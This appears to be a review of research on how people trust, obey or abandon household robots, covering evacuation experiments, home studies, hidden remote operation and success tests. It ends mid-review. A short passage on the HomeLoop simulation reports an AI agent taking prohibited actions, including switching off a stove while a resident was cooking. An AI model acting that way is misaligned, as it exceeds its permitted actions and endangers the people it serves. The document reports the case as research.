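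In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked drivers to report changes in trust during the run as well as at the end. Twelve people drove the robot with changing reliability, and another 16 also saw a display of its confidence. Yanco reports that early failures affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones, and that a questionnaire at the end can miss this difference. People tend to remember the beginning and end of an experience best, so an owner's rating at the end of a week may be a poor guide to how they felt when the robot was dropping things midweek.

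### A maze with a bad guide

The team behind the staged fire also tested evacuation robots on a screen, with very different results. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find their way out of two simulated office buildings, one after the other. Before each building, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. A good guide led them to the exit in about 30 seconds. Some bad guides wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit, and others went to a corner with no exit and stopped.

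In one version, participants' $1 bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero at 90. In the other, the screen announced an emergency, and participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

| | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an untested robot | 90 of 106 (85%) | 90 of 129 (70%) |
| Dropped the robot after it failed | 18 of 60 (30%) | about 30 of 60 (50%) |
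| Dropped the robot after it succeeded | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

Dropping the bad guide was the right decision, although people often cite this result as a loss of trust after a single mistake. Without telling participants, the researchers made each robot perform in the second building as it had in the first, so everyone who kept a bad guide was relying on a robot that would fail again. Even on a screen, over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, at 70% versus 17% in the bonus version and about 50% versus 3% in the emergency version.

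The odds probably don't explain the difference between the versions. Before choosing, participants in the bonus version read that people with a fast robot typically earned about $1, people with a slow one earned nothing, and people without a robot earned about 50 cents. Those in the emergency version read that people typically survived with a good guide and died with a bad one, and that about half of those who went alone survived. In both versions, a robot was worth having only if it was more likely than not to be good.

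The bonus and emergency versions differed in how much people cared about the outcome. About half of the bonus participants ranked money as their main motive, and the rest split almost equally between saving time and having fun. Of the 42 people who kept a bad guide, 20 did not say that they trusted it. Robinette and colleagues list reasons for 36 of the 42: 15 were curious, nine thought the robot did better than they would alone, six expected it to improve, and six had not noticed that it had done badly. The correlation between saying that one trusted the robot and choosing it for the second building was higher in the emergency version (0.75) than in the bonus version (0.42).

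The kind of failure made almost no difference. In the bonus version, 21 of 30 people kept the robot that wandered and 21 of 30 kept the one that stopped in a corner. The researchers had chosen these two failures because people could recognise them. In pilot tests, they also tried robots that circled, searched everywhere except the right place, or drove into a wall near the exit. Participants were slow to recognise these failures, and some followed a searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The 50% figure therefore applies to failures that people notice. A household robot's failure may look like success, for example when it leaves a vase too near the edge of a shelf.

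### The weight of an early failure

Trust in machines usually falls faster than it rises. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials and rated their trust after each one. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of its two faults. In the paper's own experiment, with 75 people and a software task, failures also moved trust more than successes did.

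This asymmetry alone would not make people give up on a good robot. Suppose a failure lowers trust by 1.5 times as much as a success raises it, a ratio that Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, attributes to a pooled analysis of earlier studies. If the robot succeeds with probability p, trust rises over time whenever

p > 1.5 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 60%. A robot that shelves vases safely 90 times in 100 would gain trust steadily, as long as its owner kept using it.

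The danger is that an owner stops using a good robot after an early failure. Suppose an owner thinks a new robot is equally likely to be good, succeeding 90% of the time, or poor, succeeding 50% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the chance that the robot is good falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, so some caution is reasonable. Three successes in a row would bring it back to 54%. But one good robot in ten fails on its first attempt, and an owner who then stops using it never sees the successes that would have changed their mind.

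People may also decide on too little evidence. Participants in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality experiment, judged a robot's reliability before they had seen enough of its performance. In *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, a simulated car's mistake at the start significantly affected people's trust.

It is less clear whether trust comes back. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found that people were slow to regain trust in software after a period of low reliability. Trust did recover in Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues' *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (2013). Twelve people walked beside a small robot and steered it with a gamepad through a maze of one-way arrows taped on a tarpaulin, while a tablet on the robot showed directions chosen by a hidden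 experimenter. The directions were good on the first and last of four runs, but on the middle two they led people on a long detour or into a dead end. Trust ratings fell on the bad runs, though with so few people the fall was not statistically significant. Ratings rose again on the last run, but nobody gave the robot a 10, as several had at first. The participants had to keep walking with the robot even if they distrusted it, so they saw it improve.

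### Pooled results

Hancock and colleagues have twice combined the results of many studies to find out what affects trust in robots. Their 2011 meta-analysis, as Robinette and colleagues summarise it, covered 11 papers and found that robot performance was most strongly associated with trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Kalluri tabulates the results of the 2021 update.

| Factor | Correlation with trust | 95% interval | Studies | People |
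|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 66 | 3,471 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 24 | 1,277 |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 12 | 618 |
| Person's characteristics | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 19 | 1,032 |
| Team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 8 | 483 |
| Task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 13 | 577 |

Squaring a factor's correlation with trust gives the share of the variation in trust associated with that factor. For performance, that share was 12% in the 2011 analysis and 36% in the update. The 20% for other attributes covers predictability and how clearly the robot shows what it is doing, as well as human-like looks. Kalluri gives the total as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The rows of the table add up to 142, so that total probably includes each study once for every factor it examined.

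These correlations show that people's trust responds to how well a robot works, which is somewhat reassuring after the experiments in which people obeyed faulty robots. But the 2011 analysis measured perceived trust, so it is weak evidence of what people did. In the bonus maze, trust fell by 53% after a failure, but use of the robot fell by only 30%. Trust can also correlate strongly with performance and still be poorly calibrated. If every owner expected their robot to succeed 20 percentage points more often than it did, their expectations would still correlate perfectly with the robots' performance.

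### Software that makes mistakes

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for giving up on a machine that outperforms people. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between an algorithm's forecast and a human forecast, made either by themselves or by another participant. According to Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), the main result was that people who had seen the algorithm make errors chose it less often, although it was more accurate on average, and were more forgiving of human errors. People who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than the human forecast.

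Logg, Minson and Moore then gave people identical advice and varied only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

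The two findings are compatible. People are often willing to use an algorithm at first, particularly in place of a stranger's judgment, and become less willing after watching it fail. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, observed both tendencies when people played rock-paper-scissors with software recommending moves. People used the advice less after early errors and more after early successes. Rejecting the advice once also made them more likely to reject it again, even though they could see after each round what it would have won them. An owner who shelves the vase by hand, however, does not find out whether the robot would have dropped it.

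These findings are about forecasting software, whose errors don't break anything, so they probably understate how strongly people react to a robot that damages things. In Morales, Carter and colleagues' *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, people met a real robot, and their rate of helping it fell from about 81% to 60% after failures that caused damage or threatened to hurt someone.

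### Wanting to keep control

People also turn down robots they consider capable. Mason and colleagues describe an experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa in which a robot combined a person's arm movements with its own planning to reach for an object. When the object was hard to grasp, most people preferred the robot to take over, and they praised its precision. When it was easy, opinions were split because some people felt more in control without the robot's full help. After seeing the robot make a mistake, people distrusted the mode that did not let them step in.

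A simple comparison can separate a mistaken refusal from a reasonable one. Handing over a task makes sense when

qL + v < e + hL

Here q is the robot's chance of failing, h is the person's own chance of failing, L is the loss from a failure, e is the effort of doing the task by hand, and v is the value the person places on doing it themselves. Suppose the vase is worth 100 (L), the effort is worth 1 (e), and the robot drops 5 vases in 100 (q). An owner who drops 1 in 100 and does not mind the work should decline the robot's help, because the expected loss with the robot is 5, while the expected loss and effort without it total 2. An owner whose hands shake and who would drop 15 in 100 faces a total of 16 without the robot, and should accept its help unless keeping control is worth more than 11 to them.

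If both owners refuse the same robot, an observer who knows only that it succeeds 95% of the time cannot tell whether either has made a mistake. A refusal is an error if it comes from a wrong belief about q or h. If it comes from v, it is a preference, and correcting the person's trust will not change it. For example, someone who wants to set the pace of their own meal may decline a feeding robot that never spills.

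Few of the refusals in the maze experiments came from a wrong belief about the robot. Of the 60 people who had a good guide in the first building, six went without it in the second. Three had no complaint and wanted to try by themselves, and only two said they expected the robot to do worse. In the emergency version, another 39 people turned down a robot they had never seen, and many wrote that they would not trust a machine with their life. Two-thirds of the robots on offer were bad guides, so accepting an untested one was risky, although the participants could not have known this.

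Mason and colleagues describe two clearer errors. One participant paid more attention to driving properly than to the directions, went the wrong way, and rated the robot poorly for pointing in the wrong direction, when it was showing the most efficient route. Another recognised a maze from an earlier run and immediately took the long path they remembered, although the robot would have recommended a shorter one. A few participants also said they would not want the robot at home because they did not need it. They were probably right, since the mazes were easy enough to solve without help. One of them suggested the robot would suit somebody with a disability.

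### Why people obey some robots and drop others

The experiments that found obedience differ from those that found rejection in several ways at once.

| Experiment | How people chose | The robot's earlier failure | Who stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's house | The robot asked them in person | A wrong selection and wrong turns | The absent friend | About as many complied as with a working robot |
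| Staged fire | The robot pointed and nobody mentioned another exit | Going to the wrong room beforehand | The participant | All 13 who had seen the failure followed |
| Arrow maze | They could ignore any direction | Bad directions in the same task | The participant, whose pay depended on time | People ignored 38 of 514 directions (7%) |
| Bonus maze on a screen | They picked "robot" or "no robot" in advance | Bad guidance in the same task | The participant, through the bonus | 18 of 60 dropped the robot |
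| Emergency maze on a screen | They picked "robot" or "no robot" in advance | Bad guidance in the same task | The participant, in a game | About 30 of 60 dropped the robot |

Physical presence may explain only part of why people obeyed the robots they met and stopped relying on the ones on a screen. The arrow maze fits this pattern, though its 7% underestimates resistance because the experimenter changed the directions to suit anyone who strayed. But Morales and colleagues found that people helped a real robot less after it had caused damage, and Desai's drivers took over from a real robot hundreds of times. The self-driving car experiment ran both online and in person, and decisions followed a similar trend in each. Its car was simulated both times, so it tested the effect of coming to a laboratory more than that of standing next to a machine.

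*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) suggests that people may have followed the robot in the fire because they were under time pressure or because they saw it as an authority figure. Many people stopped using the robot in both screen mazes even though the mazes were timed, but they made that choice before the clock started. The volunteers in the fire had to decide while the alarm was sounding. Time pressure may therefore matter only if people are under it when they choose.

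The results differ partly because of who stood to lose. Guests in the friend's house risked somebody else's plant and privacy. People in the mazes risked their own bonus or survival, and more of them stopped using the robot when the stakes felt higher. Robinette and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their emergency maze and the odd requests. But the volunteers in the fire experiment all followed the robot, even though they had the most to lose if they believed the smoke was real.

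People who use a robot repeatedly can judge it by its record, which matters more when it concerns the same task. A guide that has just failed to find an exit will probably fail to find the next one, whereas the fire robot had only got lost on the way to a meeting room. People in the mazes therefore had better reasons for doubt than the fire volunteers did, and some of the apparent conflict between the experiments may reflect sensible behaviour in both. The arrow maze is a partial exception. People who had just had good advice there followed the robot into a dead end, and only one of the six who met the dead end first strayed from its directions.

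How easy it was to do without the robot fits the results best. In the screen mazes, participants were explicitly given the option of going alone, and they read how well people did without a robot. In the fire, many people did not notice the other exit. Desai's drivers could take over at any time but had too much else to do, and those who had ignored the most warnings relied more on the self-driving mode. In the arrow maze, following the tablet was less work than looking ahead for a better path.

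None of these experiments changed one condition while holding the rest constant, so the ranking is a judgment. A direct test would repeat the staged fire with a sign on the conference room door reminding volunteers, as they leave, that they can also go out the way they came in. If many then did not follow the robot, the lack of a visible alternative would explain much of the obedience. Robinette and colleagues say they do not know whether the on-screen test or the smoke-filled hallway is closer to a real emergency.

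Both situations occur in a home. An owner deciding whether to ask a robot to put away a vase, like a maze player, has time to think and can do the task by hand instead. If the robot stops halfway with the vase in its gripper and asks the owner to clear the shelf, the owner has to answer at once and may not think to take the vase back.

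## Surveys and studies of robots in people's homes

The experiments on obeying and rejecting robots were mostly brief, and participants did not take the robot home. An owner decides whether to let a robot into the house, then lives with it for months. Surveys cover the decision, and evidence on what happens afterwards comes from a few long studies, mostly of robots that clean floors or talk.

### Stated willingness to have a robot

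YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* (2025) reports a January 2025 poll of 1,247 US adults, 38% of whom were interested in a robot to help with household tasks. 93% wanted help with floors, 87% with dishes, 86% with laundry and 55% with the care of children or elderly people. YouGov does not state whether these task percentages are of all respondents or only the interested ones. They are probably of the interested ones, since only 38% of all respondents were interested in a household robot. If so, about 35% of all adults wanted help with floors and 21% with care.

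Later that year, *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), a survey of more than 1,000 US consumers by the consulting firm Altman Solon, found a higher share, 65%, interested in owning "an advanced home robot". Opinion may have shifted in ten months, but the wording also differed, and "an advanced home robot" may sound more appealing than help with chores.

People are much warier of robots that provide care than of robots that clean. For DDG's *Trusting the Machine* (2026), 1,000 US and 500 UK adults said how they would feel "seeing autonomous human-shaped robots" in various jobs. Robot nannies and babysitters in the home would make 41% of the Americans and 42% of the Britons very uneasy. The figure was 33% in both countries for home nurses and personal caregivers, and 24% in the US and 22% in the UK for waiters, cashiers and similar jobs.

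Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) gives a similar order, with 50% of adults preferring a robot for cleaning shared spaces and 12% for caregiving. According to Cleanzine (2026), the survey covered 9,000 adults in nine countries and defined a robot broadly enough to include factory machines. Its questions were mainly about workplaces, but CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving* reports from the same survey that 32% of UK adults would be comfortable with a robot at home, compared with 63% in China.

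The most detailed results by task come from a much smaller study, Radka, Layne and Cakmak's *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*. Its 40 participants looked online at AI-generated pictures of robots helping older adults. For each task, they chose between a humanoid and a robot built for that task alone.

| Task | Humanoid | Single-purpose robot | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
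| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Managing medicines | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |

Participants described the single-purpose robots as more reliable, smaller and less intrusive than the humanoid. Those for vacuuming, medicines and stairs resembled existing products, which may partly explain why people preferred them. Few people rejected both robots for any task, but anyone who found the humanoid unacceptable could pick the other robot instead. In a second study, 36 people judged each robot separately, and 17% to 56% of them, depending on the task, found the humanoid unacceptable.

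The second group also rated statements such as "I would trust this robot to perform this task reliably". Their median rating was positive for every task except being carried on the stairs by a humanoid. However, they had seen only pictures, and had been told to assume that the robots were extensively tested and approved by the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US. Some participants gave that approval as their reason for trusting the robot. The group also looked at marketing images of three real humanoids, 1X's NEO, Figure 02 and Tesla's Optimus, and generally agreed that they were reliable and safe. Ratings like these cannot reflect a robot's actual ability, because the people giving them know nothing about that ability.

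People who would depend on the robot may answer differently. Radka and colleagues asked a panel of six people with disabilities, who already used robots at home, whether they would like a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, and all six said no.

Price also limits how many interested people intend to buy a robot. In Altman Solon's survey, 69% would not pay more than $5,000 and 25% would not buy a home robot at any price. About 5% would pay $10,000 or more, or one person for every 13 who expressed interest. Stated intentions are therefore a fair guide to the order in which people would hand over tasks, but a poor guide to how many will buy a robot. They don't indicate whether people would leave the room while the robot worked, which none of the ten statements in Radka and colleagues' questionnaire covers.

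People's answers also assume that the robot does only what it appears to do. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories about a robot that deceives someone. In one, a housekeeping robot secretly films while it cleans. In the others, a care robot lies to a woman with Alzheimer's disease about her late husband, and a shop robot pretends to feel pain. Participants judged the secret filming the most deceptive and approved of it least, and they often held someone other than the robot responsible. These are also opinions about a story, but they suggest that owners will mind secret filming more than a comforting lie, and will blame whoever set it up.

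### Six months with a talking rabbit

For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to start using it, and useful for them to continue.

The robot was Karotz, a rabbit-shaped device 30 cm high with movable ears and a light in its belly. It took voice commands, played the radio, read out news and weather, and gave reminders. It had no arms, so trusting it too much could not seriously harm its owners.

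Interviews from the project give a rough idea of when people stopped using their robots. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018) followed 21 households between October 2012 and May 2013. All 21 gave interviews before the robot came and on the day it arrived. Eighteen were interviewed after two weeks, 17 after a month, 13 after two months and seven after six months. The paper reports that some participants stopped using their robots before the end of the study, but a missing interview does not prove that a household had done so.

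Four of the study's 21 households (19%) dropped out in the first month, and 4 of the remaining 17 (24%) in the second. Over the next four months, 6 of the last 13 dropped out, or about 14% a month. Most participants said after one month that the novelty had begun to fade, and by two months it had gone completely. The dropout rate was highest in the month when the novelty disappeared, but with so few households, that peak could be chance.

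Few of the reported reasons concern trust. A student who had tried most of the programs said the robot was more like a toy and became boring. Going back to checking the weather on a phone because it is quicker is not undertrust, since the person has not misjudged the robot.

The interviews offer limited evidence of how owners explain failures. After two weeks, most problems arose because the robot worked poorly rather than because people lacked experience. Yet when a function failed, one woman first wondered whether she had set it up incorrectly. Drivers in the slalom experiments seemed to have similar trouble telling the robot's mistakes from their own. Owners who blame themselves for a robot's failures will overestimate how well it works.

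*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) reports that owners' opinions of Karotz fell at first and later rose. It connects the rise with the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The average could also rise because owners who disliked the robot left the study. For example, if 7 of 21 owners rate the robot 6 out of 7 throughout and the other 14 rate it 3, the average is 4. If the 14 leave, the average becomes 6 although nobody has changed their mind. The 2018 paper describes something close to this, noting that the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits once the people who had rejected it were gone.

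If owners think better of a robot as they become familiar with it, it can gain their trust without improving. But average ratings can also rise because less satisfied owners leave the sample, even if no owner's trust has changed. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing early and late ratings from the same people.

### Vacuum cleaners, toys and exercise robots

Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta and visited each one five times over about six months. Only one household dropped out, after the fourth visit, and three participants bought another Roomba as a gift for relatives. Participants got to keep the robot, and they could have stayed in the study without using it, but the contrast with Karotz fits the view that people keep using robots they find useful. The Roomba cleans floors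 that get dirty again every week, whereas Karotz reads out the news, which most people already have a phone to do.

By the two-month visit, owners had begun to report technical problems. These do not seem to have made them give up on the robot, perhaps because a stuck vacuum cleaner does little damage. In an earlier study that Sung and colleagues describe, people also cleared obstacles out of their Roomba's way. An owner who does this every day may credit the robot for a success rate that depends on the floor being clear, and be surprised by what it does when a guest leaves a scarf on the carpet.

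*Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) covers 321 children aged eight and nine who had a small robot called Cozmo at home for eight weeks. Acceptance fell most steeply after two to four weeks. Children rarely refused the robot from the start. They stopped using it later or used it on and off, mainly because they had other toys or did not feel like playing with it. The children's own reports captured the general pattern but were less suitable for measuring exactly how much they used the robot, and interview studies probably share this weakness.

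*Assimilation of socially assistive robots by older adults* found more divided reactions among 19 people aged 75 to 97, who had Gymmy, a robot that leads physical exercises, in their homes for six weeks. Some enjoyed the robot and made it part of their lives, while others disliked it and were disappointed. Both groups rated socially assistive robots more highly at the end of the study than before it. This rise is harder to attribute to participants leaving than the rise in opinions of Karotz, because it occurred even among the people who disliked Gymmy.

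In *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, older adults kept social robots at home for one to twelve months. Guilt was one of the feelings that affected whether they used the robots. Someone who turns a robot on because leaving it idle seems unkind looks like a satisfied user in the usage data, and perhaps like a trusting one.

### Novelty and uneventful use

The novelty effect is a change in people's behaviour that occurs because something is new and fades as they get used to it. It is a problem for most home studies because early enthusiasm makes a product look more successful than it will be. The fading may be the greater worry when a robot handles breakable or hot things, because people also pay less attention to the robot as it becomes familiar. Sung and colleagues cite a large guide robot in a hallway that people began to ignore within days, and a three-month trial in which people forgot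 about a robot while it was out on a mission.

Months without an accident are evidence that a robot is reliable, and an owner is right to relax somewhat. But the evidence is weaker than it feels. Suppose a robot does one task a day and breaks something once in every 100 tasks. The chance that its owner sees no breakage in 60 days is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

More than half of such owners would have seen no breakages. But sixty successes in a row are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a breakage rate of almost 5 in 100, so they are far too little evidence to conclude that the robot never breaks anything.

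Owners who watch a robot less see fewer of its mistakes, so it looks more reliable. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 tasks, and that the mistakes leave no trace, such as wiping the worktop with the cloth it used on the floor. An owner who watches all of the first 100 tasks sees about five mistakes. If they then relax and watch only 20 of the next 100, they see about one. The robot appears five times better, which gives the owner a reason to watch even less, although only their attention has changed.

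A one-hour experiment would miss the slow decline in how often people check on a robot before it fails. If the robot did ten tasks in the hour, nine in ten participants would see no breakage, so researchers usually stage a failure, which only tests how people react to one. The robot is also new to most participants, who have agreed to spend the hour with it and have little else to do. To detect the decline, researchers would have to record how often owners check on the robot in the first week and again in the third month, and compare both with how often it fails.

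The home studies did not do this, so the claim that people grow overconfident is an inference. The studies do show that people can stop noticing a robot. After two months with Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot that reads the weather, a mother told de Graaf and colleagues that it had become normal and she was no longer fully conscious of it. In their review of earlier research, they also report that people who become familiar with a technology are more willing to ignore its shortcomings. Forgetting about Karotz is harmless, though, and people may stay more alert around a robot that could hurt them, such as one holding a kettle.

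### Home robots on sale in late 2026

Few general-purpose robots have reached homes, so evidence from vacuum cleaners and talking toys has to substitute for evidence about them. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. He estimated that the number doing actual work was in the low thousands and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. These figures are one founder's guess and cover all settings, not just homes.

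The most prominent home robot is NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is a soft-covered humanoid that is about 1.68 m tall and weighs about 30 kg. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. In July 2026, Mielnik expected the robot to appear in American homes at the end of the year.

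*Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) describes 1X's NEO robot as shipping to US homes, but *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described it in October as available for pre-order. Both are minor sources. The number of paying households with a working NEO is therefore uncertain, and probably small.

The reports agree more on how NEO works. Mielnik writes that it will not be fully autonomous at first and that operators will control it, which raises doubts about privacy. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, which published *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), reported in late October that the robot was on sale but that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praises NEO's hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but writes that the robot needs reliable autonomy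 before it can handle everyday chores.

Other companies are further from putting robots in homes, or hire them out instead. Tesla now aims to deliver Optimus to customers in late 2027 and blames the delay on the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Figure advertises its humanoids for housework, and Altman Solon gives a target price of $20,000 for the Figure 03, but Altman Solon's example of Figure robots at work is a BMW body shop. Live Science's *Have your say* reports that the startup Tau Robotics hires out robots in San Francisco to vacuum and wipe down counters, part of a market that includes cleaners at $30 an hour. A customer who hires a robot for an afternoon has even less time than an owner to learn what it does well.

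Buyers who follow the news can learn that people may operate NEO remotely, but they learn less from promotional videos. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten robot videos from six makers on 28 October 2026 for a statement, in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had such a statement, one was partly labelled, and five had none. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. None of the videos had a label showing when a person was steering. Token Runner is a small site and the sample is small, but some of the videos had millions of views. A post by 1X with its NEO launch video had 69 million impressions, and nothing in the post's text indicated whether the robot was autonomous.

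If no label says whether a person was controlling a robot shown loading a dishwasher, viewers cannot tell whether the robot can do the task alone or only has hands good enough for a person to do it remotely.

### Remote operation and the owner's judgment

An owner who was told at purchase that operators sometimes take over still doesn't know whether the robot or an operator loaded the dishwasher this morning. Without that information, the owner is in much the same position as a participant in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person secretly controls the robot, except that nobody explains the set-up afterwards.

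A short calculation shows how far off the owner's estimate could be. Let a be the share of tasks that the robot can finish alone, and r the share of its failures that an operator turns into successes. The owner then sees a success rate of

a + (1 − a) × r

If the robot finishes 60% of tasks alone and the operator completes 90% of the rest, the owner sees 96 successes in 100 tasks. An owner who credits all of them to the robot overestimates its success rate by 36 percentage points.

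The robot and operator together succeed 96% of the time, and an owner can reasonably rely on that figure as long as an operator is always available. If the connection fails, all the operators are busy, or the company cuts their hours to save money, success falls to 60% with no visible change in the robot. Operators also have more time to prevent some failures than others. A person watching through a camera can free a robot stuck at a cupboard door, but a vase slips out of a gripper in a fraction of a second. The few failures that operators don't prevent may therefore include the ones that owners most want to avoid.

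Hidden operation also hides the robot's improvement from its owner. If new software raised the robot's own success rate from 60% to 90%, the owner would see a rise only from 96% to 99%. The owner's trust would hardly change even though the robot needed help a quarter as often. This is poor resolution, but it is not the owner's fault. If an operator does a whole chore slowly, an owner who does not know about the operator may decide the robot is clumsy and stop asking it to do things it could manage alone.

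A light or message that shows who is in control would let the owner keep separate records for the robot and its operators. If operators take all the glassware and leave the plastic cups to the robot, a 95% success rate in autonomous mode applies only to plastic cups, so the owner needs to know which tasks the robot did alone as well as how many. Developers' published bench tests are the nearest substitute for this information, but they cover other rooms and other objects.

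Remote operation also lets someone see inside the home, much as the housekeeping robot that secretly films does. An owner who agreed to occasional help may not realise when someone is looking through the cameras. This is a privacy problem whether or not the robot drops anything, and an owner who discovers it could lose trust in the company while still judging correctly how reliably the robot holds objects.

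### Comparison groups, failure records and access

In the Karotz and Roomba studies, every household received a robot. Without comparable households that received some other new device, researchers cannot tell how much of the fading interest was specific to robots. Sung and colleagues describe one earlier study with such a comparison, in which a Roomba was still in use after a year while an ordinary vacuum cleaner had been replaced.

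Measuring trust calibration requires comparing similar homes whose robots fail at different rates. If people watch the less reliable robots no more closely than the others, their trust does not reflect how reliable the robots are. Few ethics boards would let researchers give families a robot deliberately made worse, but a software update that improves the robots in some homes before others would allow almost as good a comparison.

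Neither study includes a count of failures to compare with people's opinions. Roomba owners rated ease of use, usefulness, emotional attachment, entertainment and effect on the household, but did not report how often the robot got stuck or missed a room. *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots*, a review of research on robots for older people, recommends supplementing questionnaires with observation and records of use. To study trust, researchers would also need to know, for each task, whether the robot succeeded, whether an operator helped and whether the owner was watching. The robot's cameras could record most of this, but 48% of people in YouGov's poll were already worried about privacy and data security.

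Manufacturers are best placed to collect such records, but they also have a commercial interest in what the records show. Independent studies are starting on a small scale. Monash University's *Home helper robots* describes a planned project with about 18 Australian households, including early adopters, families with young children and older adults. Each household will take part for three to five months. If every household gave its robot five tasks a day for four months, the researchers would have about 10,800 tasks to study. That would be enough to examine failures that happen once in 100 tasks, with about 108 expected, but a serious accident that happens once in 10,000 tasks would be expected only about once.

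## Tests of how often household robots succeed and whether they can predict failure

The home studies did not record how often the robots succeeded, so the evidence comes from tests by developers and researchers, many of which were run in simulation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which its robots had entered before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version of the model without Figure's pretraining on records of human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

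The standard was strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying succeeded only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that Figure also counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. However, Figure had already trained the model on these three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. The 56% result is weak evidence about any other chore, such as shelving a vase. Figure also chose the chores and ran the trials itself. Even so, Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework.

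Helix 2.5 in the 30 unfamiliar homes matched the success rate of its predecessor, Helix 02, at a single site where Figure had collected training data. Because both the model and the home changed, this comparison doesn't show how much a robot's success rate falls in a new home. *HomeLoop* (2026) changed only the home, in simulation. It tested an agent run by Google's language model Gemma on household tasks in one main house and ten others. Gemma passed 73 (42%) of 174 combinations of home and task, all of which a scripted program could complete. If it had done as well as it did on the same tasks in the main house, it would have passed 105 (60%).

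Gemma also made errors in the new homes that it had never made in the main house. It took a prohibited action in 15 episodes, and in seven of eight homes it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. An owner who knew only its record in the main house would have had no reason to expect these errors.

Some robots have higher reported success rates, mostly on simpler work. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on six household tasks for the research group Epoch AI in February. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics reported 99.4% success at folding more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, but napkins are uniform and the robot stayed in one place. Laundry and tidying were the only tasks for which Rivière and Denain found evidence that robots' skills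 transfer to new homes, and they advise readers not to assume this for other tasks. Their review is independent, but most of its measurements come from the companies.

### Short and long tasks

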